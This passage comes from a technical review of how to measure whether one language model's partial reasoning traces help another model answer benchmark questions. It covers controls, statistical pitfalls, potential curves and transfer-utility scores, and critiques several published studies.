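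| Author model (alone) | Reader model (alone) | 25% cut | 50% cut | 75% cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B (68.06) | Gemma-3-1B (36.28) | 41.76 (+5.48) | 49.86 (+13.58) | 55.26 (+18.98) |
| Gemma-3-4B (68.06) | Llama-3.1-8B (47.76) | 43.60 (−4.16) | 53.24 (+5.48) | 63.80 (+16.04) |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.80) | Gemma-3-1B (36.28) | 36.16 (−0.12) | 38.50 (+2.22) | 41.98 (+5.70) |
| Llama-3.1-70B (60.80) | Llama-3.1-8B (47.76) | 42.18 (−5.58) | 46.26 (−1.50) | 50.06 (+2.30) |

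The first quarter of a Gemma-3-4B trace raised Gemma-3-1B's accuracy but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's. The drop is unlikely to be due to chance, because it is more than four points, and with 5,000 questions the standard error of the difference between two accuracies near 45% is about one point. At the 75% cut, Gemma-3-4B's traces raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 16 points, so an experimenter who tested only the early cut would have reached the opposite conclusion about whether the traces help.

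The paper attributes such losses to differences in style between model families and to early errors that grow as the second model builds on them. Nearly a third of Gemma-3-4B's traces end in a wrong answer, and some of those have presumably gone wrong by the first cut. The prompt may also contribute, because it puts the unfinished reasoning directly after the question in the user's message, with no label, and the reader model might take it for part of the problem. The drop might not appear if the same text were placed inside the reader model's own reasoning.

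Uplift is safer to calculate from the accuracies than from the paper's "normalized relative gain" column. The paper defines this gain as the change from the accuracy of the model that wrote the prefix, divided by that accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B continuing Gemma-3-4B at the first cut, that gives (43.60 − 68.06) / 68.06, or about −0.36, but the printed value is +0.3196. The "cross-model degradation" column does match the accuracies, but it also compares the result with the score of the model that wrote the prefix. At the 75% cut, Llama-3.1-8B is about 6% below Gemma-3-4B in relative terms and 16 points above its own baseline. The 16-point gain is the relevant figure for what the text contributed, while the 6% drop matters to someone who wants to save money by handing over the work.

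### Seven reader models on the same traces

Aggarwal and colleagues compared many more reader models, but gave them complete traces. Four author models (Gemma3-27B, Llama3.1-8B, Phi4-Reasoning and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1) each wrote one trace per question. Seven reader models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, all received the same traces. The questions came from two sets of arithmetic word problems (GSM8K and SVAMP) and two multiple-choice sets (ARC-Challenge for science and CommonsenseQA for everyday knowledge).

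The study uses two measures of success. Verifiability is the share of all questions on which the reader model gives the author model's answer, whether or not that answer is right. Correctability is the share of the reader model's unaided mistakes that it corrects when it sees the trace, counting only questions that all four author models answered correctly. The last two columns of the table show how much correctability varied among the reader models and among the author models.

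| Benchmark | Verifiability | Correctability | Spread across readers (points) | Spread across authors (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.6% | 73.2% | 50 | 6 |
| SVAMP | 96.0% | 73.4% | 45 | 6 |
| ARC-Challenge | 81.9% | 64.0% | 50 | 17 |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.5% | 74.0% | 34 | 12 |

Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that how much a trace helps depends mainly on the reader model. The seven reader models ranked in a fairly similar order of benefit whichever author model wrote the traces (average rank correlation 0.67), but the ranking of author models by how much they helped varied widely between reader models (0.13). A reader model's size was a poor predictor of how much it benefited. On GSM8K, traces corrected 80.9% of Llama3.2-3B's mistakes but only 48.9% of Falcon3-10B's.

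The design somewhat favours this conclusion. The study keeps only questions that all four author models answered correctly, which removes what may be the largest difference between their traces. Each reader model is tested only on questions it got wrong, so the set of questions differs between readers.

The unaided scores are a bigger concern. Gemma3-12B answered only 50 of the 757 ARC questions correctly, while random guessing among four options would get about 189 right. The much smaller Gemma2-2B answered 524 correctly. Ignorance can't explain a score that far below chance, so Gemma3-12B probably answered in a form that the scoring program could not read. With a trace, 95% of its supposed mistakes disappeared, but much of that gain may come from fixing the format. Without this model, the spread across reader models on ARC falls from 50 points to 24, and the figures at both ends of that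 range are based on very few mistakes, 31 for Llama3.1-70B and 22 for Phi4-14B.

The arithmetic baselines are also low. Llama3.1-70B solved 304 of 833 GSM8K questions, which is surprisingly few for a model of its size on school-level problems. The paper says each reader model received only the question, but it doesn't print the prompt. The prompt used with a trace is a direct request for the final answer. If the prompt without a trace was too, the models had to do several steps of arithmetic without writing anything down. Correctability would then compare a trace with no working at all, and the reader model's own working might have fixed many of the same mistakes.

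The correctability and verifiability figures reported for GSM8K can't describe the same traces under the same prompt. Falcon3-10B got 688 of the 833 questions wrong alone, and a correctability of 48.9% means that it still got about 350 of them wrong when given a trace. The author models had answered all of these correctly, so the reader and author models disagree on over a quarter of the full 1,319 questions. The reported verifiability of 97% allows for only about 40 disagreements. Perhaps the traces included the author model's final answer in one condition and not in the other. Until someone resolves this, the broad finding that reader models differ a great deal seems more reliable than any particular percentage.

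Even with sound baselines, correctability would not be the same as uplift. Let b be the reader model's baseline, C the share of its mistakes that the text corrects, and H the share of its correct answers that the same text spoils. Then

uplift = (1 − b)C − bH

With b = 0.9, C = 0.6 and H = 0.05, the text corrects 60% of the mistakes but raises accuracy by only 1.5 points. Correctability also includes corrections that happen by luck. A model that solves a problem half the time will correct half of its failures on a second attempt without the text. Having the model retry the same questions unaided would show how much of C is due to luck.

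### Problems the reader model cannot solve alone

A stricter test is whether partial reasoning lets a model solve problems it can rarely solve alone. In *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) kept only the problems that a reader model solved at most once in eight attempts. They then placed the first 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of a stronger model's trace (from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-235B or QwQ-32B) at the start of the reader's reasoning and let the reader continue.

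The prefixes helped little in mathematics. On the problems that were this hard for all ten reader models, no model succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. On each model's own set of hard problems, the success rate was higher, ranging from 19.7% to 35.0% and averaging 26.7%. However, 18.6% of the prefixes already contained the correct answer. If all of those led to success, the other prefixes would account for only 8.1 points of the average, and about one in ten of them would have worked. The true proportion must be somewhat higher, because Li and Goyal found that models often rejected a correct answer in the prefix and continued with incorrect reasoning.

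Even these low rates may overstate how much the prefixes help. A problem that a model solves 10% of the time has an 81% chance of passing the filter of at most one success in eight attempts. On such problems, the model would succeed on 10% of new attempts without a prefix, which is higher than the best result on the shared set. An experimenter who selects problems the model usually failed therefore needs a new round of unaided attempts as a baseline.

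On the shared problems, better solvers made slightly better use of another model's reasoning. The four stronger reader models scored 6.0–9.2% and the six weaker ones 3.0–8.7%. On their individual sets the order reversed, with 19.7–22.5% for the stronger models and 27.1–35.0% for the weaker, probably because a stronger model fails on harder problems. Reader models are therefore comparable only on the same questions. The five best solvers in the study did not take this test in mathematics because they failed too few problems, so the results don't show how the strongest models would do.

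Success rates were much higher for programming, at up to 47.3% on the shared problems, but most of the guiding reasoning for programming already contained the answer.

Bachmann and colleagues are more optimistic. Qwen3-0.6B improved on AIME-2025 when given only 20% of a trace from Qwen3-32B, and traces from GPT-OSS-20B helped too. They also gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, which are not reasoning models, partial solutions from Qwen3-235B to AIME-2024 problems. Both improved quickly, and Bachmann and colleagues report that the weaker models began to answer questions they had failed before. These partial solutions came from the tidy write-up that Qwen3-235B produces after its reasoning, so 20% of one probably covers more of the argument than 20% of a raw trace.

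The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A reader model's accuracy over a whole contest can rise because it now usually solves problems it used to solve occasionally, and Li and Goyal excluded most such problems. Each AIME also has only 30 questions, so a few of them can noticeably change the accuracy curve. The evidence that prefixes make a reader model more reliable on problems it can already sometimes solve is considerably better than the evidence that they let it solve problems it otherwise couldn't.

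### Reader models from the same family

Models from one family often share training data, and developers train some of them on the outputs of larger models in the family. A prefix from a model in the same family may therefore look more like the reader model's own writing. That could inflate the uplift, since an unrelated model might benefit much less from the same text.

Bachmann and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B gained more from Qwen3-32B than from GPT-OSS-20B, but those two author models differ in size and ability as well as family. *Reasoning Relay* concludes that family plays a "decisive role", but the accuracies it reports don't support this. The smallest uplifts in the table above are for Llama-3.1-8B reading Llama-3.1-70B, two models from the same family.

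A fairer check is whether each reader model does relatively better with its own family's traces. At the 25% cut, Gemma-3-1B's uplift was 9.64 points higher than Llama-3.1-8B's when both read Gemma traces, and 5.46 points higher when both read Llama traces. Family might explain only the difference between these two gaps, about four points. That difference was similar at the 50% cut and gone by the 75% cut.

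Roytburg and colleagues have the clearest evidence of an effect. They replaced the reader model Phi-3-Mini with the stronger Qwen2.5-14B and measured how much each author model's score, averaged across cuts, changed. On MATH, the average gain was 0.332 for the four author models built on Qwen and 0.242 for the other eight. The Qwen-based models rose by an average of two places in the ranking on MATH, one on GPQA and half a place on a set of law-school logic puzzles (LSAT). Li and Goyal, however, found no extra benefit when the prefix came from the model that had supplied the reader model's training examples.

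Model family seems to matter somewhat, but not predictably. Anyone comparing author models from several families should use reader models from at least two families, preferably including one reader unrelated to any of the author models.

### Whether a different reader model changes the ranking

A ranking of author models would mean very little if every reader model favoured different traces. Roytburg and colleagues checked for this by ranking the same 12 author models with each of three small reader models. The table gives the Spearman correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

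| Reader models compared | MATH | GPQA | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B | 0.797 | 0.958 | 0.930 |
| Phi-3-Mini and OLMo-3-7B | 0.964 | 0.818 | 0.863 |
| Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-3-7B | 0.800 | 0.825 | 0.808 |

A correlation of 0.80 is strong agreement, but with 12 models it still means that a model typically moves about two places in the ranking. The top and bottom are fairly secure, but a gap of one or two places in the middle means little.

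Stronger reader models ranked the author models much as Phi-3-Mini did (correlations of 0.74 to 0.93), but they usually separated them less clearly. On the 151 MATH problems, Phi-3-Mini's average accuracy across cuts ranged from 0.49 with the least helpful author model to 0.75 with the most helpful. For Qwen3-4B using its reasoning block, the range was 0.83 to 0.98. *Rewarding Progress* gives reason to expect this narrower range.

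These scores don't subtract the reader-only baseline. Subtracting it wouldn't change the ranking if every author model faces the same questions, but it is needed to tell whether the traces helped. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B solve about 21% of MATH problems unaided, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 53.1 points above their average on the 151-problem subset. If the small models did about as well on the subset as on the whole benchmark, Llama-3.3-70B solved roughly 74% of the subset unaided. With prefixes, its average accuracy ranged from 62% to 85%, depending on the author model. The least helpful traces would then have lowered its accuracy by about 12 points, while even the least helpful traces for Phi-3-Mini more than doubled that model's accuracy. Yet the two reader models ranked the 12 author models in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.916.

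## Ruling out length, style and copied answers

A reader model can do better with a prefix for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reasoning. The prefix makes the input longer, which gives the model more computation. It looks like careful work, which may lead the model to work carefully too. It contains words, such as the name of a theorem, that could help even if they were shuffled. It may also state the answer. An experimenter can test each explanation by replacing the prefix with an altered text.

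| Rival explanation | Control | What the control keeps |
|---|---|---|
| More context | Random tokens | Length |
| The look of careful reasoning | A trace about another question, cut to the same length | Length and style |
| Stray useful words | The same tokens in random order | Length and vocabulary |
| A stated answer | The same trace without the answer, or an earlier cut | Everything except the answer |

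### Random, swapped and shuffled traces

Ballon and colleagues tried random, swapped and shuffled text on GPQA Diamond (198 questions) and MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions), with three runs for each of five open models. They drew the random tokens uniformly from the model's vocabulary, excluding special markers. For the swapped text, they took a trace at least as long from another question and cut it to the right number of tokens. The models had to answer immediately. The table gives accuracy without reasoning, in per cent, and the change in percentage points with each full-length text.

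| Benchmark and model | No reasoning | Original | Random | Swapped | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA: Qwen3-4B | 30.8 | +23.6 | +4.2 | +3.0 | +9.3 |
| GPQA: Qwen3-8B | 30.8 | +18.2 | +3.7 | +1.9 | +5.1 |
| GPQA: Qwen3-14B | 38.4 | +24.1 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +6.7 |
| GPQA: gpt-oss-20b | 40.6 | +25.1 | −0.2 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
| GPQA: gpt-oss-120b | 42.3 | +30.8 | −3.9 | −3.0 | +0.3 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen3-4B | 40.4 | +29.2 | −0.3 | −6.2 | +6.7 |
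| MMLU-Pro: Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | +18.1 | +0.7 | −7.2 | +4.7 |
| MMLU-Pro: Qwen3-14B | 50.4 | +26.2 | −0.8 | −14.1 | +6.2 |
| MMLU-Pro: gpt-oss-20b | 42.5 | +32.1 | −1.0 | −18.4 | +10.5 |
| MMLU-Pro: gpt-oss-120b | 46.4 | +33.1 | −1.6 | −13.3 | +10.8 |

The original traces added 18.1 to 33.1 points and beat every control by at least 13, so length, style and vocabulary can't explain most of the gain. The significance tests treat three runs on one question as three separate questions. This makes small effects, such as the +4.2 points for random tokens, look more certain than they are, but the main gaps are too large for it to matter much.

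The individual controls are imperfect. Random tokens from many languages may confuse a model, which could hide a small benefit from length. A swapped trace often contains the other question's answer, and a model that copies that letter will be right about one time in four on GPQA but only one time in ten on MMLU-Pro. This may be why swapping did more harm on MMLU-Pro. Copying also means that the gap between original and swapped traces can exaggerate the benefit of the original. For gpt-oss-20b on MMLU-Pro, 18.4 points of the 50.5-point gap are harm from the swapped text. Shuffled tokens still include the correct letter, perhaps several times, so part of their modest benefit could come from the answer itself.

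None of these controls removes answers that the second model could copy from the original traces, and Ballon and colleagues describe no other step that does. The correct letter appears at the end of both complete traces they print. They attribute the gains to content specific to the question, and the evidence supports this, but such content can include the answer itself, as in "the answer is D".

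They also ran the controls only on the model that had written the trace. A different model might be more easily misled by a swapped trace, or more confused by random tokens, so a test with a second model needs its own controls. The swapped traces should come from the same model that wrote the originals, and the lengths should match in the reader model's tokens, since the reader does the extra computation in question.

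### Style when the reader model continues

Style can have a much larger effect when the model is free to go on reasoning. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied only the first two tokens of each response. The first was a full stop followed by a blank line, and the second was the word "Okay". They tested this on Olmo-3-7B, a base model, meaning one without the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Its accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 42% to 78%, slightly above the 75% of a version trained with reinforcement learning. Longer responses don't explain the gain, because some other openings led to responses about twice as long but lower accuracy than with no opening.

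"Okay" begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in a late stage of this model's training data, so it probably acts as a cue to write that kind of text. Wang and colleagues tested this by replacing "okay" with "chicken" throughout that data and retraining the model. Accuracy with "Chicken" as the opening rose from 2.4% with the original data to 37.2% with the edited data.

The Qwen3-4B trace that Ballon and colleagues print also begins with "Okay". An opening like that could raise some reader models' accuracy even before any mathematics appears. A reader model that already reasons at length would probably gain much less, since it tends to start that way unprompted. For other reader models, a condition that supplies only the first few words of the trace is worth adding. A swapped trace has the same opening, but its irrelevant content could cancel the benefit and hide the effect of style.

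### Removing the answer

Copying is the most serious problem for forced answers, because nearly all first successes on AIME came after the answer had appeared in the prefix. One remedy is to delete every sentence that states the answer, as Pal and colleagues did. This keeps late steps in the test, but the deletions change the text and can leave gaps in the argument.

Roytburg and colleagues ignored every prefix in which the answer had already appeared, without changing the text itself. For MATH, they searched for the correct answer in typical places, such as after "therefore" or inside \boxed{}. For GPQA and the LSAT puzzles, the model Gemma-4-12B judged whether each sentence settled on an option. They then re-ranked the 12 author models by the reader models' average accuracy across cuts. As a separate check, they ranked the author models using only the first half of each trace, where answers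 are rare. The last two columns give each new ranking's Spearman correlation with the ordinary one.

| Benchmark | Answer statements detected | Traces with a detected answer in the first half | Agreement, answer-free prefixes | Agreement, first half only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 74% | 15.6% | 0.867 | 0.930 |
| GPQA | 86% | 12.6% | 0.608 | 0.846 |
| LSAT | 71% | 10.2% | 0.923 | 0.958 |

With each author model's scores averaged over the three benchmarks, the answer-free and ordinary rankings agreed at 0.839. Copying therefore doesn't seem to determine the overall ranking, though it can greatly change a single model's position. In the answer-free ranking, Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA.

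Agreement between rankings also can't show how much uplift remains, since every score could halve without changing the order. The answer-free scores are hard to interpret too. QwQ-32B's score on MATH rose from 0.528 to 0.554, although removing stated answers should make the task harder. This may have happened because the remaining late prefixes came disproportionately from traces in which the detector had missed the answer. The detector missed about a quarter of the answer statements in a hand-labelled MATH sample. Its detection rates on the other benchmarks are rough because those samples contained only 7 and 21 statements.

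Using only early cuts avoids most of these difficulties. In the first half of the traces, only 5–10% of prefixes contained a detected answer. But the test then leaves out any useful steps that come late, which may include the hardest part of a solution.

Even perfect detection of stated answers would miss answers that the text only implies. In the exoplanet question mentioned earlier, the planets are labeled a to d and the answer choices A to D, but the orders differ, so planet c is choice D. The gpt-oss-20b trace identifies planet c as the likely answer well before it matches the planet to a capital letter. A search for "D" would find no answer in that part of the trace. In the worked example with the identity, a search for 869 would likewise miss the answer in "784 + 84 + 1".

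There is no sharp boundary between a partial trace that gives the answer away and one that completes most of the solution. Experimenters can at least report accuracy with the trace cut at several distances before the answer first appears. For some problems, they can also change the numbers. If the reader model receives the whole worked trace but has to find the square root of 31 × 32 × 33 × 34 + 1, copying the trace's answer gives 869, while applying the identity gives the correct answer, 1,055.

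### Length as a rival explanation for a ranking

Length is a separate problem when comparing author models, because a model might rank highly just for writing more. In Roytburg and colleagues' data, the score correlates with average trace length at 0.685. They fitted a line predicting the score from length and ranked the models by their residuals. This ranking agreed with the original at 0.729 across all 36 combinations of author model and benchmark. On MATH and GPQA separately, the agreement was 0.406 and 0.441, and with only 12 models, neither value is statistically distinguishable from zero.

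The 0.729 is weaker evidence than it appears to be. For ordinary correlations, the agreement between a score and what is left of it after a straight-line adjustment for length is always

√(1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the score and length. With r = 0.685 this comes to 0.729. Rank correlations follow the formula only approximately, but the figure is essentially another way of stating how closely the score follows length. It would be about the same if everything else in the score were noise. A more convincing check would be whether length-adjusted rankings from different reader models agree with one another.

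Adjusting for length can also remove a real effect. A trace may be long because it includes steps that other models skip, and those steps may be what helps the reader model.

### Why models can gain from training on meaningless traces

Some training experiments seem to contradict the finding that another question's trace doesn't help. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Some models learned from the solutions alone, and others learned to write out the steps of a standard search algorithm before the solution. A third group learned from each maze's correct path paired with the search steps for a different maze. The models trained on these swapped traces solved 83.3% of new mazes of the same type, though none of the traces they wrote was a valid search of the maze they were given. Models trained on correct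 traces solved 79.9%, and those trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%.

A follow-up with two of the same authors gave a different result. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used artificial arithmetic word problems for which a program can check every step. They trained models on problems with up to 15 operations and also tested them on longer ones. The table gives accuracy in per cent for both studies.

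| Traces in the training data | Mazes | Arithmetic, up to 15 operations | Arithmetic, 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 87.6 | 18.0 |
| Correct | 79.9 | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| From another problem | 83.3 | 81.7 | 16.5 |
| Correct, with the start shuffled | – | 99.9 | 83.9 |

In arithmetic, swapped traces were worse than no traces at all, so the benefit found in mazes is not general. On the longer problems, they did about as well as always answering zero, which scores roughly 15%. In the experiment in the last row, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled about the first fifth of each trace, and the models learned to write a scrambled block followed by readable steps. More surprisingly, accuracy hardly changed even though no trace passed the checker. The scrambled part still contained the names and values, so the later steps could presumably still use them. *State over Tokens* (2025)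 describes reasoning tokens in general this way, as a store for the state of a computation, which need not match their meaning as English.

These results are compatible with those of Ballon and colleagues because training on a trace and reading one are different interventions. In a reading experiment the model's weights stay fixed, and the experimenter compares

P(correct | question, original trace) with P(correct | question, swapped trace)

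for that one model. In a training experiment the swapped traces change the weights, and each resulting model then writes its own trace before it answers. Over 500,000 examples, the maze models could learn that the trace had no bearing on the maze and that the path had to come from the maze itself. An ordinary reasoning model has learned from traces that usually concern the question, so it is likely to treat an unrelated trace as relevant and be misled.

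Results from training sets that mix correct and swapped traces fit this explanation. Valmeekam and colleagues found that a small share of swapped traces lowered accuracy, which recovered as the share approached 100%. They conclude that consistency matters more than meaning. It is less clear why the swapped traces helped so much compared with no traces, though the extra computation may be part of the reason.

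The maze models also show why a second model is useful. Their traces accompanied a large gain in accuracy, but each trace described a search of some other maze, which could hardly help a different model find the path. A trace can therefore be useful to the model that wrote it without being informative to other models.

### The minimum controls

A published claim that partial reasoning helps a second model should come with at least these results, all from the reader model and in the same answering mode as the main test:

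- The reader-only baseline.
- Accuracy with a swapped trace of the same length from the same author model, with its answer statements removed. The original prefix should beat both this and the baseline, since a harmful control is easy to beat.
- Accuracy with the prefix's own tokens shuffled, again without the answer.
- Accuracy on prefixes that end before the answer first appears, along with the share of answer statements that the detector catches in a hand-checked sample.
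- For free continuation, accuracy with only the opening words of the trace.

Random tokens are a useful extra control, but the swapped trace already matches the prefix in length. The controls don't have to be run at every cut. In a test with ten cuts, running three controls at every cut would quadruple the number of runs, while running them at two cuts would increase it by 60%.

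## Turning the results into a score

A test with ten cuts and two answering modes produces twenty accuracy figures for each pair of models, before any controls. Researchers usually reduce these to one or two numbers. Some scores track how the chance of success changes along a single trace. Others average over many traces, or replace accuracy with the probability that the reader model assigns to the correct answer. These scores can differ sharply for the same trace.

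### Potential

In Bachmann and colleagues' notation, the potential of a prefix (the chance of reaching the correct answer from it) is

pot(c; x) = P(y = y* | x, c)

where x is the question, c the prefix, y the answer the model reaches and y* the correct answer. The randomness comes from the model's own sampling, so potential depends on the sampling settings as well as on the text. Nobody can calculate it exactly, because that would mean adding up every possible continuation. Bachmann and colleagues instead restart the model N = 128 times from the same prefix and take the share of restarts that end correctly.

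The standard error of that share is

√(p(1 − p)/N)

where p is the true potential. It is largest at p = 0.5, where it comes to 4.4 percentage points for N = 128. The difference between two neighbouring points on a curve can have a standard error of up to 6.3 points. If all 128 restarts fail, the true potential could still be as high as about 2%.

Estimating a whole curve takes roughly N × K × T/2 tokens, where N is the number of continuations sampled at each cut, K is the number of cuts, and T is the length of the trace. With 128 continuations at each of 20 cuts, a 10,000-token trace needs about 12.8 million tokens. That much sampling makes sense for studying one trace closely, but it isn't needed for an average over many questions. With 1,000 questions and a single attempt at each, the standard error of the average accuracy is at most 1.6 points, so extra computing is usually better used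 on more questions.

A stretch of text may be necessary even if it leaves the potential unchanged. Bachmann and colleagues point out that if a model always gets a certain long multiplication right, writing it out doesn't change the chance of success, even though the model still has to do it.

A variant called stability is the share of restarts that reach the trace's own final answer, whether or not it is correct. An experimenter can measure stability without an answer key. But correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, because models sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early.

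### Why potential rises on average along correct traces

Let Mₜ be the author model's potential after t tokens of its own trace, so that M₀ is its success rate from scratch. If the restarts use the same settings as the original run, the next token in the trace is simply one of the tokens that a restart could have produced. The current potential is then the average of the potentials after each possible next token, weighted by how likely that token is:

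E[Mₜ₊₁ | first t tokens] = Mₜ

A sequence with this property is called a martingale. The potential's average over all the model's traces, correct and incorrect, stays at M₀ throughout.

The picture changes if the experimenter keeps only the correct traces. A prefix with potential Mₜ leads to a correct answer with probability Mₜ, so promising prefixes are more likely to survive the selection. The average over correct traces is

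E[Mₜ | correct] = E[Mₜ²] / M₀

The steps of a martingale average to zero whatever came before, which gives

E[Mₜ₊₁²] = E[Mₜ²] + E[(Mₜ₊₁ − Mₜ)²]

The last term can't be negative, so the average potential of correct traces can't fall. Bachmann and colleagues prove the same result with Bayes' rule and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality.

Suppose a model solves a problem 40% of the time. Half of its traces open with a good idea, which raises the potential to 70%, and half with a bad one, which lowers it to 10%. The average across all traces is still 40%. But seven-eighths of the correct traces began with the good idea, so their average potential after the opening is 62.5%. Among the incorrect traces, it is 25%.

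Selecting only correct traces guarantees that the average curve rises when a model continues its own traces. The curve would rise even if the model wrote irrelevant text and then guessed, since the potential of its correct traces would jump at the end. The rise is therefore not evidence of good reasoning.

The theorem also allows individual curves to fall, because it applies only to averages. The erratic curves that Bachmann and colleagues observed therefore don't contradict it, although their paper describes them as doing so. Strictly, the theorem also applies only to cuts at a fixed number of tokens. The halfway point of a trace depends on the trace's final length, so an average curve plotted by fraction of the trace could in principle dip.

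None of this carries over to a second model. Let Rₜ be the reader model's chance of success from the same prefix. The author model still chooses the next token, and it chooses with its own probabilities, so Rₜ need not equal the average of the values that follow it. Selecting the author model's correct traces gives

E[Rₜ | correct] = E[RₜMₜ] / M₀

which can go up or down. If the author model always switches to a terse private notation, its own potential might stay at 90% while the reader model's falls from 50% to 30%. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't cover forced answers, even when a model reads its own trace, because answering at once is a different process from the one that wrote the text.

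An advantage of using a second model is that its average accuracy could have fallen, so a rise is a real finding, although selecting correct traces can still contribute to it.

### What individual curves look like

Bachmann and colleagues measured potential along correct traces from AIME-2024, leaving out questions that a model always solved. They divided each trace into 20 parts and looked for four features:

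- An insight is a rise of at least 40 points in one step, not counting the last two steps.
- A late spike means that the potential was still below 5% at the second-to-last point.
- A tangent is a fall of at least 30 points, which may take several steps.
- A monotone curve never falls by more than 10 points in one step.

The table gives the share of traces with each feature, in per cent. Only the two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

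| Model | Insight | Late spike | Tangent | Monotone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40 | 20 | 5 | 45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62 | 14 | 9.5 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46 | 6 | 33 | 15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 37 | 5 | 40 | 17 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55 | 10 | 41 | 15 |
| Qwen3-32B | 36 | 0 | 18 | 36 |

Insights are common for every model, which suggests that a few steps often account for much of the difficulty. But insight rates are hard to compare between models. A 40-point rise is possible only from a success rate of 60% or below, so a model that usually succeeds from scratch has less room for one.

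The paper reports that tangents are more common in reasoning models and connects this with overthinking, where a model finds the right answer and then abandons it. The table shows the difference only within the Qwen models. Llama-3.1-70B is not a reasoning model, but its tangent rate is more than twice that of Qwen3-32B.

The monotone column is the most sensitive to sampling error. If the true potential stayed at 50% throughout, over half of the curves would still show a drop of more than 10 points somewhere by chance alone. Curves that stay near 0% or 100% have much less noise.

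A trace from Qwen2.5-7B, on a geometry problem about boxes, contains most of these features. The model first writes the radius in terms of the sides, and the potential rises. It then applies a standard inequality that gives too weak a bound, and the potential drops sharply. The potential recovers when the model infers that two sides must be equal, and again when it finds the root of a cubic equation. The last rise comes from simple arithmetic that the model tends to get wrong.

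The size of a rise therefore reflects what is difficult for that model, which may differ from what a person finds difficult. In another trace, the model sets up two equations and solves for the first unknown, and the potential hardly changes. It then rises steeply when the model substitutes that value to find the second unknown, which most people would find easier. In a third trace, the potential rises sharply at the word "corresponding", perhaps because the word leads the model to write down actual values instead of continuing to refine its calculation. Bachmann and colleagues call these unexpected rises "jumps". A different reader model might gain nothing from the same steps.

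A late spike usually means the model guessed, as in the Qwen3-0.6B trace above, although the definition also covers a trace whose decisive step came in its last twentieth. Late spikes were much rarer on the easier MATH-500 problems, at 0.9% to 1.8%. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. For these, Bachmann and colleagues raised the threshold from 5% to 25% and found late spikes in 19% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's correct traces.

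Correct guesses can raise a model's score on pass@k, a common measure that counts a question as solved if any of k attempts is correct. A model choosing at random among the 1,000 possible AIME answers would have a 63% chance of being right at least once in 1,000 attempts. When Bachmann and colleagues excluded answers with late spikes, the pass@k scores of both Qwen2.5 models on AIME-2025 fell markedly.

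Most guesses are wrong, so an analysis of only correct traces misses most of them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) includes incorrect traces and measures each step by its advantage, which is how much the step changes the expected outcome. In incorrect responses, the steps that most often had a large effect were those stating the final answer. The paper suggests that models with their thinking mode turned off often invent a wrong answer at the very end.

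Potential also gives full credit to a prefix that merely states the answer. Bachmann and colleagues built traces to maximise potential by sampling several candidate passages, keeping the one with the highest potential, and repeating until the trace reached an answer. The resulting traces were more concise, and their potential rose more steadily. But the researchers point out that with unlimited candidates, the procedure would select a lucky guess at the answer. Anyone who uses potential as a training reward would face the same problem.

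### First-order and second-order transfer utility

Roytburg and colleagues wanted a score for an author model as a whole. Their first-order transfer utility is the reader models' average accuracy across all positions in the trace:

U₁ = (1/|X|) Σₓ μ(x)

X is the set of positions, from 2% to 100% in steps of 2%, and |X| is the number of positions. μ(x) is accuracy at position x, averaged first over traces and then over reader models, so that each reader model has equal weight. The experimenters test a prefix after every third sentence, assign it to the nearest position, and fill any gaps by linear interpolation. U₁ is essentially the area under the accuracy curve. The spacing hardly matters, since steps of up to 20% gave almost the same ranking of author models (correlations of at least 0.965).

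U₁ doesn't subtract the reader-only baseline b. Subtracting it gives the mean uplift, U₁ − b. Leaving b out doesn't affect the ranking if every author model faces the same questions, but otherwise it can seriously distort it. Suppose a reader model solves 40% of the easy half of a benchmark unaided and 5% of the hard half. One author model solves only the easy half and another solves everything, and the experimenter scores each on the questions it got right. If both write useless traces, the weaker author model gets a U₁ of 40% and the stronger one gets 22.5%.

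Roytburg and colleagues give two incompatible descriptions of how they selected questions. The main text says they used only problems that all the author models solved, while the formula and the appendix refer to each author model's own correct traces. They report 49,991 correct MATH traces in their analysis of leaked answers. That number isn't divisible by 12, the number of author models, so at least that analysis can't have used one shared set of problems.

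Their second-order transfer utility measures how evenly the reader model's first successes are spread along the trace:

U₂ = −Σₓ h(x) log h(x) / log |X|

Here h(x) is the share of traces for which the reader model is first correct at position x, leaving out traces where it never succeeds. The numerator is the entropy of these shares, which measures how spread out they are. Dividing by log |X| puts the result between 0 and 1. It is 0 if every first success comes at the same position and 1 if first successes are spread evenly across positions. As with U₁, the published score averages over reader models. The score is meant to be low for traces that state the answer immediately or leave all the crucial steps until the end.

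### An invented example

Suppose a reader model attempts ten problems, of which it can solve three unaided. The experimenter cuts each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and the reader model solves 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 problems at these cuts. First-order utility is

U₁ = (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.6 + 0.8 + 1.0) / 5 = 0.64

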